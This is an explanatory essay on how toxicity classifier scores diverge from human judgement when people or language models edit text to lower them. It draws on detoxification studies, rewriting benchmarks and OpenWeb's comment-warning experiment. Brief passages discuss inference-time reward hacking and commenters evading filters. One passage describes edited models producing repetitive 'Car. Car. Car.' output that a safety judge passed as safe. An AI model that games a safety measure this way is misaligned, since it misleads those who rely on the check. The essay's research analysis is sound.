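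If human ratings rise linearly with toxicity scores, with correlation r, a rewrite that scores one standard deviation below average is expected to have a rating r standard deviations below average. Picking the lowest-scoring of ten rewrites is therefore expected to lower human-rated toxicity by 1.54 × r standard deviations. The same formula applies if a writer ignores the score and picks the rewrite that seems least toxic, but r is then the correlation between the writer's judgement and the raters'.

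| How the writer picks one of ten rewrites | Fall in toxicity score | Fall in human-rated toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score, when scores correlate 0.8 with ratings | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| Lowest score, when scores correlate 0.2 with ratings | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| Own judgement, which correlates 0.6 with ratings | 0.18 | 0.92 |

All the falls are in standard deviations. The 0.18 figure assumes that scores have a correlation of 0.2 with ratings and that the writer's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

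With the weak classifier, the score-guided text scores far better than the unaided text (1.54 against 0.18) but is rated clearly worse (0.31 against 0.92). RECAST produced the same pattern. It can occur without anyone making the comment more toxic, since both writers end up with text that is less toxic than the average rewrite. More rewrites hardly help the score-guided writer, who would need about 300,000 to match what the unaided writer achieves with ten.

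If writers combine the score with their own judgement in the best proportion, the fall is 0.94, barely more than the 0.92 from judgement alone. If they give both equal weight, the fall is only 0.82. So a weak score does little harm to writers who treat it as a hint, and most of the damage comes from trusting it over a better judgement. Writers can easily make that mistake when the score is a precise number above the text box and their judgement is a vague feeling.

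The correlations in the table are illustrative, and evaluations seldom report the real ones. The example also assumes that the rewrites are independent, but most people revise one draft step by step. Finally, it assumes that both writers choose from the same kind of rewrites, but RECAST suggested words to its users, which probably changed the rewrites they had to choose from.

The falls are measured from the average rewrite, so they equal the improvement on the original only if the average rewrite is as toxic as the original. If it is more toxic, each text's improvement is smaller by that difference. Converting the falls from standard deviations to score and rating units requires the standard deviation of each among the rewrites. If both are 0.2, the score falls by 0.31, while the rating falls by 0.25 with the good classifier and 0.06 with the weak one. The measurement gap is then 0.06 for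 the good classifier and 0.25 for the weak one.

The bell curve and the straight line simplify the arithmetic but aren't essential. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the result of best-of-N selection depends on the score only through the average true value at each score rank, which it estimates among answers to the same prompt. Recalibrating a classifier therefore changes the scores and the size of the gap but not which rewrite scores lowest. It makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't help a writer choose between two versions of a comment.

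*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) obtains a similar result by treating the score as the true value plus random noise. The true gain is then a fixed fraction, between 0 and 1, of the gain in score. Under these assumptions, selecting on the score still improves the true value, but by less than it improves the score.

### When an edit makes a comment more toxic

Human-rated toxicity can rise in absolute terms only if one of the assumptions fails. For example, the correlation between scores and human ratings among rewrites might be negative. If it were −0.2, picking the lowest-scoring of ten rewrites would raise human-rated toxicity by 0.31 standard deviations. The correlation could be negative for a comment whose only swear word makes it sound friendly, or if raters find a cold, polished put-down more contemptuous than an outburst.

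The average rewrite might also be more toxic than the original, for example because a suggested word gives the sentence an unpleasant new meaning. With a correlation of 0.2, the benefit of choosing among ten rewrites would be cancelled out if the average rewrite were more than 0.31 standard deviations more toxic than the original.

Human ratings could also fall along with the score for most rewrites but rise again among the lowest-scoring ones, if those turn out to be sarcastic. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a toy example with a "hacking threshold", beyond which selecting harder on a measure reduces the true value it stands in for. A program that compares thousands of drafts might be more likely to cross such a threshold than a writer who compares three.

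El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on its largest errors. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Harm is more likely when the errors are long-tailed, meaning mostly small but occasionally enormous. The lowest-scoring of a great many texts then tends to be one whose toxicity the score greatly underestimates, rather than a harmless one. The proofs concern ever stronger optimisation, so they apply better to automated rewriting than to a person with ten drafts.

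### Why the correlation among edits can be low

A classifier can rank most unedited comments correctly by vocabulary alone, because hostile words and hostile messages usually occur together. Replacing an insulting word removes the feature the classifier relies on most but can leave the message unchanged.

The training data also contain few examples of implicit toxicity, which is hostility expressed without hostile words. Wright and colleagues note that the comments in their Wikipedia data are mainly direct insults built on recognisable words and phrases. Their counterexample, "you're smart for a girl", contains no word that is offensive by itself.

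Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, built a test set called SASS to test Perspective's toxicity scores. It contains 250 short texts in ten categories, eight of them kinds of toxicity such as blackmail, classism and sexual harassment. The other two are neutral remarks and harmless texts likely to score too high, many of which contain swear words. One harassment example is "You look so good in that dress, and probably even better with it off." Perspective gave it 22.9%, while the human score was 85.0%.

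| Category in SASS | Average human score | Average Perspective score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusionary | 83.6% | 23.4% |
| Stereotyping | 81.4% | 31.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 80.0% | 21.9% |
| Gaslighting | 56.5% | 15.5% |
| Neutral | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Harmless but likely to score high | 5.4% | 80.9% |

Perspective rated all 18 harmless texts with swear words as toxic. Piedras and colleagues also cite Gröndahl and colleagues (2018), who inserted a swear word into "You are great" and found that its score from an older version of Perspective rose from 0.03 to 0.82. The edit was to a single text and barely changed its meaning.

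SASS greatly exaggerates how often Perspective is wrong. For each category, Piedras and colleagues brainstormed 15 texts and checked them against Perspective to make sure the toxic ones scored below 0.5, then wrote ten more using what they had learned. The three researchers also provided the human scores, following rules that required them to assume a hostile context, bad intentions and a reader who might take offence even if most would not. Under these rules, "You shouldn't think that way" counts as highly toxic, although most people who saw it by itself would probably not mind it.

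SASS is relevant to editing because three people wrote hostile sentences and kept those that scored low. A writer who rewords a comment until the display turns green does much the same thing, less deliberately. Because of this selection, SASS can't show how common such sentences are in ordinary discussion, but it does show that the three people had no great trouble finding them.

Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, tested whether changing only the offending words is enough. A language model rewrote 60 texts twice, once allowed to change only the words marked as harmful and once free to rephrase the whole sentence. All 31 annotators compared every pair without knowing which version was which. They preferred the broader rewrite for 39 texts and the narrower one for 15, with no clear winner for the other 6. When annotators favoured the broader rewrite, their most common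 main reason (36% of those judgements) was that the narrower one left too much harm in place.

Here the score agreed with people's judgements. On the half of the texts for which Park reports Perspective scores, broad rewrites lowered the score by 0.527 on average, and narrow ones by 0.424. So a classifier can detect some of the harm that remains after word-by-word editing, and the correlation between scores and human judgement need not be low among edited texts.

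Among the texts that Park classed as mild, broad rewrites were preferred 26 to 1, but among the strong texts, narrow rewrites were preferred 14 to 13. This may be because removing a slur fixes much of a text built around it, whereas a mild put-down has no single word to remove. Park assigned the two classes by a rough rule and warns against treating them as a scale of severity.

Thresholds make narrow edits more attractive, because a writer who needs a comment to pass a filter gains nothing by improving it beyond what the filter requires. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. Contestant, who knows the rule, may then change an input at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant leaves accepted inputs alone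 and otherwise makes the lowest-cost change that gets the input accepted, provided it costs less than 2.

A commenter trying to get past a filter wants to rewrite as little as possible and still say what the comment was meant to say. The edit that best meets both aims keeps as much of the message as can pass the filter. If the message was mainly hostile, most of the hostility stays too.

### A correlation can shrink by itself

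Writers who stop editing once a comment scores below the threshold also narrow the range of scores, because their edited comments collect just below it. A narrow range lowers the correlation between scores and human judgement even if the classifier works exactly as before.

Suppose scores and ratings both have a spread (standard deviation) of 1 and a correlation of 0.80. The rating is then 0.8 times the score plus unrelated variation with a spread of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the spread of the scores shrinks to 0.25, the part of the rating that follows the score has a spread of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, while the unrelated part still has 0.6. The total spread of the ratings is then √(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.63, and the correlation falls to 0.2/0.63, or about 0.32.

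One point of score still corresponds to 0.8 points of rating after editing, so the fall in correlation from 0.80 to 0.32 does not show that Goodhart's law has ruined the classifier. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills. The correlation between two tests then probably falls because the students differ less in a skill that both tests require, but no student is worse off.

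The slope, the change in human rating per point of score, is a better guide to whether the classifier still tracks human judgement. If editing has only narrowed the range of scores, the slope stays the same. If writers have lowered their scores without improving their comments, the rating changes less per point, and edited comments get worse ratings than unedited comments with the same score.

The same distinction applies to the ten rewrites, where the slope and the correlation were identical because the spreads were equal. Rewrites of one comment often have similar scores, so the correlation between their scores and ratings may be low even for a good classifier. Picking the lowest-scoring rewrite then improves the text little, but the score also falls only slightly, so the measurement gap stays small. Whether the score overstates the improvement depends on the slope, while the correlation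 determines whether it is a better guide than the writer's own judgement.

### Changing the comment or only its score

Hardt and colleagues introduce their game with a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes. Books at home do predict success, but parents respond to the rule by filling their attics with unread ones. In the game, Jury's decision is correct if it fits the original input, before any changes. This suits the example because unread books don't make a child a better pupil.

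The assumption that every successful edit is deception suits comments less well. Someone who deletes a threat has written a different comment, and a filter that lets it through has made no mistake. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeats one of Hardt and colleagues' experiments and finds that accuracy drops from 81% to about 54% (guessing would give 50%) once inputs change in response to the rule. A method that correctly anticipates the changes recovers almost all of the loss. But the true labels in this simulation never change, so it counts every successful edit as deception. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) rejects the premise of fixed true labels for a different reason, arguing that users' posts have no true label and that platforms should instead weigh social harm against freedom of speech. Human ratings do provide a label for toxicity, though it depends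 on who does the rating.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls an edit an improvement if it changes the true label as well as the classifier's output, and gaming if it changes only the output. Its example is a company that screens software engineers by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to pass will improve. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions change only the prediction. In both cases, the company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in its past data.

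However, a classifier that relies on symptoms doesn't always encourage gaming. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a classifier uses only a feature that the true label causes, yet people still improve because changing the cause along with the symptom takes less effort than changing the symptom alone. A swear word is often a symptom of hostility. Even a crude word-based score will lead to better comments if the easiest way to remove the swear word is to calm down and start the sentence again, but it will mostly reward gaming if the easiest way is to click on a milder word, as it was in RECAST.

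Miller and colleagues also prove that designing classifiers that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the true label. For toxicity, this suggests that more ratings of unedited comments may not be enough, because they show which words accompany hostility but not what happens when a writer removes them. Ratings of the same comment before and after an edit show this directly.

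Gaming in this sense can be honest. Miller and colleagues cite Burrell and colleagues (2019), who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a system classifies them. When someone rewords a harmless comment because the classifier wrongly flags their dialect, the edit produces a measurement gap but only corrects the classifier's mistake.

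## Does the gap appear when software produces the low-scoring text?

Some developers adjust a language model so that everything it writes scores low, and others build programs that rewrite hostile comments. A rewriting program has to keep the comment's meaning, as the human editors in RECAST did, but a language model continuing a piece of text can avoid a hostile remark by changing the subject. This difference affects the direction of the gap. When humans did the editing, readers still noticed toxicity in low-scoring text. The best-known study of language models found instead that high scores had begun to overstate toxicity. Rewriting programs probably have the same problem as human editors, although few studies have measured it directly.

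### Three ways to lower a language model's scores

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tried three ways of making a language model's output less toxic. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. It was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, to continue whatever text it was given.

The simplest method was to filter the training data. The researchers scored C4's documents with Perspective, removed those above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained a new model on the rest. Only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher, but the strictest threshold left just 22% of them, so nearly everything it removed was text that Perspective had rated as probably harmless.

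The team also filtered the model's output. The model generated up to four continuations, and the BERT classifier they had trained on Civil Comments scored each one. The program kept the first continuation that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. They used BERT so that Perspective would not both filter the output and evaluate it.

The last method, PPLM ("plug and play language model"), changes the model's internal activity while it writes. A small added classifier predicts toxicity from that activity, and the program adjusts the activity to lower the predicted toxicity while keeping the text close to what the model would otherwise have written.

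Welbl and colleagues tested the results on RealToxicityPrompts. The model generated 25 continuations of each opening, and the opening counted against the model if Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5.

| Model | Toxic openings that counted against it | Non-toxic openings that counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with PPLM, the best earlier result | 49% | 17% |
| Welbl and colleagues' model, untreated | 87% | 44% |
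| With the strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| With the output filter | 31% | 5% |
| With both filters | 8% | 1% |
| With both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues report a 17-fold reduction, from 17% for the best earlier system to 1% for their best system. Because the 1% is rounded, the true factor could be between about 11 and 35.

The measure also counts only the worst of 25 continuations. If every non-toxic opening carried the same risk, 44% would mean that about 2.3% of the untreated model's continuations scored above 0.5, and 1% would mean about 0.04%. Nearly all the continuations were harmless to begin with, so average human ratings had much less room to fall than the headline figure.

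### Lower ratings, and more false alarms

For the human evaluation, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 texts for each version of the model. At least three annotators from a pool of 49 rated each text. They saw the opening and the continuation, and used Perspective's four labels to judge whether the continuation added toxicity. High-scoring texts had become rare, so the team included extra ones and weighted the results to correct for this.

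Average human-rated toxicity fell along with the average score, and versions with lower scores generally got lower human ratings. This is good evidence that the Perspective score is useful for comparing whole models, since a developer who used it to choose among these versions would have made roughly the same choice as the raters.

A smaller test used tweets as openings, with 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect. The strictest training filter lowered average human-rated toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 after tweets in African-American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 after tweets in white-aligned English. With standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, neither drop is clearly distinguishable from chance. By the Perspective measure, the filtered model still did worse with African-American English (22% of openings) than with white-aligned English (14%), but the raters' averages did not show this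 difference.

Raters found far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 toxic than expected from their scores, and the gap grew as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. Welbl and colleagues' examples include a description of a pale ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95).

Many of the flagged texts named an identity group. Of the untreated model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", and the strictest training filter raised that share to 30.2%. The share could have risen without the model using the word more often, because other kinds of flagged text had become much rarer. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% to be toxic and the rest unclear. Identity words therefore explain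 some of the false positives, but not the ones about the pale ale and the bassoon.

The rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings, which measures how similarly the two order the texts, fell from 0.49 for the untreated model to 0.17 with both filters. Adding PPLM brought it back to 0.49, but that version had only three texts scoring 0.75 or more, the range where the scores had been wrong.

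Goodhart's law can't fully explain the gap. It predicts that filtering with one classifier will reduce that classifier's correlation with human judgement more than another's. This happened with the strictest training filter, which used Perspective. Perspective's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while BERT's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. But the output filter used BERT, and BERT's correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.62 while Perspective's fell to 0.35.

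### Why the error changes direction

Much of the pattern arises because toxic text becomes rare. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, of which people would call 400 toxic. A classifier flags 300 of those, along with 100 harmless texts, so 25% of its flags are wrong. Retraining the model then removes 95% of the toxic texts but only half of the false alarms. The classifier now flags 15 toxic texts and 50 harmless ones, so 77% of its flags are wrong.

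In this example, the number of flagged texts falls by 84%, from 400 to 65, while the number of toxic texts falls by 95%, from 400 to 20. The score understates the improvement here, but overstated it when humans did the editing.

The example assumes that detoxification removes real abuse more thoroughly than false alarms, which is plausible for both filters. A model that has seen little abuse in training will seldom write any, but it can still trigger a false alarm by mentioning a gay couple or a bassoon. An output filter based on BERT catches texts that both classifiers would flag but misses those that only Perspective would flag, and real abuse is more likely than a false alarm to be flagged by both. The filter also removes some false alarms, because both classifiers learned from online comments and share some mistakes.

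The writers in RECAST edited only hostile comments, so their edits tended to leave false negatives. The language model had no hostile message to preserve, so its low-scoring text was usually harmless.

When most of the remaining flags are false, lowering the score further mainly removes harmless text. Welbl and colleagues found signs that this was already happening. Their filtered models became worse at predicting text overall, and the decline was greater for text about women than about men, and for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans. They write that it is unclear whether even lower scores would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

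### Studies where people and classifiers agreed

*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered GPT-2 with two other language models, one trained on comments that no rater had called toxic and the other on comments that at least half of the raters had. For each possible next word, the program compares the probabilities that these two models assign. If the model trained on toxic comments assigns a word three times the probability that the other does, the program cuts the word's probability in GPT-2 to about a ninth of its original value, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

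The share of non-toxic openings for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations 0.5 or higher fell from 52% to 12.8%. Liu and colleagues then showed people pairs of continuations, one from their system, DExperts, and one from GPT-2 or an earlier detoxification method. Three people rated each of the 960 pairs. Against every competitor, raters picked the DExperts text as the less toxic one more often than the competitor's text. Against plain GPT-2, they picked it 10% more often.

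A fourfold fall in one measure and a 10% lead in the other don't establish a gap, because the measures aren't directly comparable. The raters compared single texts, while the score measure used the worst of 25. If every opening carried the same risk, only about 3% of GPT-2's continuations scored 0.5 or higher, so in most pairs neither text would have been very toxic. The study shows that people and Perspective agreed on which system was better, but not whether they agreed on how much better.

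*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it has counts from both a classifier and people, before and after a model was edited. The study examined knowledge editing, which changes selected parts of a trained model so that it refuses a harmful request. A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer was safe or unsafe, which is a different question from whether a comment is rude. Two annotators checked the answers of one edited model, Qwen2-7B, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

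People and the classifier agreed on 96% to 98% of answers after editing with a method called DINM, and on 95% to 98% after editing with a second method. The table shows the number of unsafe answers per 100 when Dong and colleagues applied DINM and tested the result in the same language.

| Language | Counted by | Before editing | After editing | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Classifier | 84 | 7 | 77 |
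| English | People | 88 | 3 | 85 |
| Chinese | Classifier | 86 | 5 | 81 |
| Chinese | People | 90 | 3 | 87 |

The classifier understated the improvement by 8 answers in English and 6 in Chinese. The gap is small and in the same direction as in Welbl and colleagues' study.

In English, 4 of the classifier's 7 flags on the 100 edited answers were false, despite its 96% agreement with the annotators. They disagreed on 4 answers, and the classifier flagged 4 more than the annotators did, so all four disagreements were answers that the classifier flagged and the annotators considered safe. The same arithmetic gives 8 false positives among 15 flags across the three DINM tests, the third of which edited the model in English and tested it in Chinese. Raw agreement stays high because unsafe answers have become rare. Corrected for chance, the English agreement falls from a kappa of 0.83 before editing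 to 0.58 after it, although the raw figure is 96% both times.

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Welbl and colleagues looked separately at high-scoring texts, where the errors were concentrated, while the 96% covers all the answers, most of which were easy to judge. The developers also had different targets for their systems. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective's scores to choose what their model learned from, Liu and colleagues relied on labels from human raters, and knowledge editing trains a model towards examples of safe answers.

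Dong and colleagues' main finding concerns a different kind of failure. Some edited models answered with endless repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car.", and the classifier passed this as safe. At one setting, three of the models produced almost nothing else. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification and count repetitive answers as failures alongside unsafe ones. Their human check could not have exposed the problem, because they ran it on the model least prone to repetition. Even with another model, people asked only whether an answer is safe would also have to accept "Car. Car. Car."

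### How a rewriting program earns its score

A program that rewrites a comment can also fail by changing its meaning, so researchers usually measure three qualities and multiply them. Protasov and colleagues describe the version from TextDetox, a competition for rewriting programs, as it stood in 2024. For each rewrite, the joint score is

non-toxicity × similarity × fluency.

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and a program's result is its average over all the test sentences. Non-toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is not toxic. For similarity, a language model turns the original and the rewrite each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a formula measures how closely the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Fluency is the overlap in short runs of letters between the rewrite and a version written by a person, which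 is an odd measure of how well a sentence reads.

Multiplying the measures gives a low overall score to a rewrite that fails badly on any one of them, but only if that measure detects the failure. Suppose the original comment is "Only an idiot would think this tax will work", and the human version is "Only an optimist would think this tax will work". The numbers below are invented but realistic.

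| Rewrite | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a child would think this tax will work" | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| "Only a genius would think this tax will work" | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| "I don't see how this tax could work" | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Most readers would probably choose the last rewrite, which makes the same point politely. Of the other two, one calls people children, which is still an insult, and the other calls them geniuses, which either reverses the meaning or sounds sarcastic. Both get more than twice the score of the polite rewrite because they copy the rest of the sentence. The classifier hardly affects the ranking, since it labels all three rewrites safe.

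A program can score well without changing the text. Suppose a classifier gives "you're smart for a girl" a non-toxicity of 0.85. An exact copy has a similarity of 1, so if its fluency is 0.80, the product of the three scores is 0.68.

Changes of meaning happen in practice too. In an early rewriting experiment, Liu and colleagues steered a model towards positive sentiment and gave it the sentence "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" The output, "A very nice restaurant", lost the complaint along with the rude language.

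Test collections leave out many of the hardest cases. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) collected toxic sentences and had native speakers rewrite them, creating the basis for the TextDetox competition. The researchers defined toxicity as vulgar or profane language, and excluded deep insults and hatred of groups. In one German example, the rewriter only had to replace a vulgar word for "bad" in a complaint about the year.

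Many candidate sentences were unusable because nobody could make them non-toxic and keep their meaning. Only 1,103 of 3,521 German sentences and 1,181 of 2,100 Arabic sentences could be rewritten. One of RECAST's writers had complained of the same difficulty. In most of the remaining sentences, the offence lies in the vocabulary, which should make them the easiest kind for a classifier to judge. Hostile comments on a platform would include many of the kind the collectors discarded.

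### Nine languages and a better yardstick

Protasov and colleagues used their benchmark of 16,600 pairs of originals and rewrites to check automatic measures against human judgement. Their relative measure of toxicity compares each rewrite with both the original and the human version. A rewrite gets 0 if the classifier scores it as more toxic than the original, and 1 if the classifier scores it as no more toxic than the human version. They compared this measure with the old one, which uses the classifier's output for the rewrite alone, and with several LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to pick the more toxic of two texts.

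They plot the correlations with human judgement on charts without listing the values, but their commentary gives the order.

| Language | Relative measure against the old classifier measure | Relative measure against prompted LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| English | Slightly worse | Worse than the best judge |
| Chinese | Better | Better than every judge |
| Russian | Better | Much worse than the best judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
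| Spanish | Better | Worse than the best judge, again DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
| Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi, Ukrainian | Better | Worse than the best judge |

GPT-4.1-mini was among the stronger judges throughout. A Llama model that had been fine-tuned for the task did best of all in five languages.

The relative measure does better than the old measure partly because it uses a newer classifier, trained on 15 languages instead of 9. The newer classifier had a higher correlation in every language even when Protasov and colleagues used it in the old way. The relative measure also depends completely on that classifier. If a program swaps an insult for one the classifier doesn't recognise, the rewrite can match the human version's score and get full marks.

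The ranking of the measures can also change from one collection to another, even within one language. On the main benchmark's Russian data, the relative measure did much worse than nearly all the LLM judges. But on a second Russian collection, from a 2022 competition, it beat both of the LLM judges that Protasov and colleagues tried, which they call surprising.

The fluency factor did worst. Its correlation with people's judgement of fluency was close to zero in seven of the nine languages, including English. The old joint score had the lowest correlation with the combined human ratings in every language.

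The annotators only compared each rewrite with its original, so "Only a child would think this tax will work" would get full marks if they found it slightly milder than the version with "idiot". The benchmark can therefore show that a program made a sentence less toxic, but not that the result was acceptable. Its data would still allow a direct measurement of the gap, by comparing each program's average fall in score with the share of its rewrites that people found less toxic. Protasov and colleagues report correlations instead, so the size of the gap for these programs is unknown.

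### How weak are the correlations?

Published figures for English and Hindi are discouraging. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) compared automatic measures with human ratings of detoxified sentences in both languages. Large language models such as GPT-3.5 produced some of the rewrites, and smaller specialised models produced the rest. The first four rows of the table show results for how well a rewrite removed the toxicity, and the last two show results for its overall quality.

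| Automatic measure | Correlation with human ratings, English | Correlation with human ratings, Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label (toxic or not) | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Joint score from the best established measures | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 as a judge of overall quality | 0.65 | 0.62 |

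GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the same ratings of the same texts, so the classifier's low correlation cannot be mainly due to inconsistent raters or to rewrites of similar quality. The classifier missed most of the pattern in the ratings. LLM judges are not generally better, though, since the small Llama model did worse than the classifier.

A program could write ten versions of a sentence and keep the one with the lowest score. If the correlations in the table also held among rewrites of one sentence, choosing by the classifier's confidence would lower the classifier's score by 1.54 standard deviations and human-rated toxicity by about 0.60 standard deviations. Choosing by GPT-4's judgement would lower human-rated toxicity by 1.14. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated their correlations across different sentences, so the true figures for rewrites of one sentence could be higher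 or lower.

The established joint score has almost no relation to people's judgements of overall quality. The rank correlation is −0.18 in English and −0.19 in Hindi, so there is a slight tendency for rewrites that people like less to score better. Mukherjee and colleagues built the joint score from the established measure of each quality that agreed best with people, so a poor choice of measures is a less likely explanation for the result.

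### A competition with two rankings

Competition entrants know how the organisers will score them, so they have a direct incentive to optimise for those measures. Some also build a classifier into their program. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025: Lexicon-Guided Detoxification and Classifier-Gated Rewriting* (2025) describes an entry of this kind. Such a program has already adapted its output to one classifier before the organisers apply theirs.

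After the 2025 TextDetox competition closed, the organisers rescored every entry. They replaced the classifier and the similarity formula with an LLM judge trained on people's choices between pairs of texts, and measured fluency with a model developed for judging translations. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) reports that one entry came first in several languages under the original scoring. Under the new scoring, it came third in both language groups, those with human-written rewrites to learn from and those without.

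That is a modest fall, and first place in several languages is not first place overall. All three factors changed at once, so the entry may have scored lower on meaning or fluency rather than on toxicity. The second ranking also came from a model that imitates human preferences, so it may reflect that model's errors, such as the one over the pronoun in the fence-post comment. The change in rank suggests that the order of the best programs depends on who or what judges them, but only human ratings of the 2025 entries could show how readers would rank them.

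## What do commenters do when a site warns them with a classifier?

Most commenters just want to post, unlike competition entrants, who set out to earn a low score. Many sites now show some commenters an author warning, a message before posting that says their comment may be toxic and invites them to edit it. About a fifth to a third of warnings lead to an edit. It is much less clear how many of the edits satisfy readers, because the companies that ran the tests mostly counted the comments their own systems then accepted. When Twitter asked people to read the edited posts, they still called about two-thirds of them toxic.

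### OpenWeb's experiment

OpenWeb runs comment sections for news publishers. In 2020, it worked with Jigsaw to test a warning on sites including AOL, Salon and Newsweek. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions* describes an experiment with more than 50,000 users and 400,000 comments, in which half of the publishers' traffic was in the test group. OpenWeb's moderation system combines Perspective with the company's own algorithm. When the system was about to reject a comment or send it to a human moderator, a writer in the test group first saw a message suggesting another look. The writer could edit the comment once, or post it anyway and accept the outcome. The control group saw no message.

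Of the users who got a warning, 34% edited their comment, 36% posted it unchanged and 12% left. The other 18% reposted it, which Simon interprets as testing the feature. Of those who edited, 54% (about 18% of everyone warned) produced a comment that the system no longer rejected automatically. The rest, about 16% of everyone warned, still had their comment rejected.

OpenWeb calls the successful edits "immediately permissible", but the term covers comments the system sent to a moderator as well as those it published, so some may never have appeared. The system also warned people about comments that were only going to be sent for review. By Simon's definition, such a comment seems to count as a success even if it was still going to be sent for review after the edit.

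OpenWeb tried several messages, some encouraging and some bluntly negative, and kept adjusting them based on how users responded, so the 34% is an average over a changing set of warnings. A site that copied one of them might get a different figure. Clear feedback with a clear instruction made users 10% to 20% more likely to act.

### What the edits looked like

OpenWeb's staff read hundreds of randomly chosen edits and sorted them into seven kinds. According to OpenWeb's press release about the experiment, *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020), 45% of those who edited their comments removed or replaced the toxic element, and 8% reshaped the whole comment. The other 47% included people who changed the wrong part, used the edit to complain about the warning, or tried to get round the filter.

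Even the edits that OpenWeb lists under the better headings vary a lot. One writer, complaining about Chinese imports, changed "crap" to "stuff" and dropped a jab at Democrats. Another still called Barack Obama a liar but removed the abbreviated vulgarity before the word. A third replaced a string of crude insults with "Waters you're headed to hell!!" Most readers would probably find that milder than the original but still uncivil.

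The staff classified what each writer had changed but did not rate how toxic the result was, so the examples don't show whether the scores differ from human judgement, or by how much. The edit to the vulgar word in front of "liar" fixed the problem only if readers objected mainly to that word rather than to the accusation.

The design of the warning also affects the gap. Writers had only one attempt after the warning, so they could not try several versions and keep the one with the lowest score, as RECAST users could with its live display. That should make the gap smaller. But a site warns people only about comments over its threshold, and some are barely over it. Almost any rewording moves the score a little, up or down, so some of these comments will pass after a change that readers would hardly notice. If every edit that passes is counted as a success, the total includes these small changes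 as well as real improvements.

### Approved by the system that objected

OpenWeb's main measure was the approval rate, the share of submitted comments that were approved. Simon reports that it was 2% to 4% higher for users in the test group than in the control group. Across whole communities it rose by 2.5% to 4.5%, and the share of "good" comments among those readers saw rose by 5% to 6%. Simon does not say who decided which comments were good, or give margins of error.

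An approval rate can rise by this much even if no reader prefers the new comments. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 comments trigger a warning and the system would otherwise reject them all, for an approval rate of 90%. With the warning, 12 writers leave and 18 edit their comments enough to pass, so the system approves 918 of 988 comments, or 92.9%. This rise of about three points is similar to the one Simon reports, and it would be the same whether the 18 edited comments had become friendly or had only lost the words the classifier recognised.

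The experiment's main weakness is that the same system was used to flag comments and to decide whether the edits had worked. Human moderators made some of the decisions, but OpenWeb did not report how many edited comments they read or what they decided. It also did not publish the comments' scores before and after editing or any human ratings of them, so nobody outside the company can calculate the gap between the scores and human judgement.

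Simon reports some outcomes that were measured without a classifier. Users in the test group were on average 3.25% more likely to return, and slightly more of them were active. These figures suggest that the warnings did not drive people away, which matters to publishers, but they don't measure how the comments read. Simon also gives a 26% "cumulative" rise in retention, which is exactly eight times 3.25%. It looks like a sum over eight periods, and does not mean that 26% more users came back.

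OpenWeb had a commercial reason to want a good result. Its *Can AI improve how we treat each other online?* offers the case study to publishers alongside a claim that its tools are "proven" to change how readers interact. This commercial interest makes the missing numbers harder to overlook, though it doesn't make the reported ones wrong.

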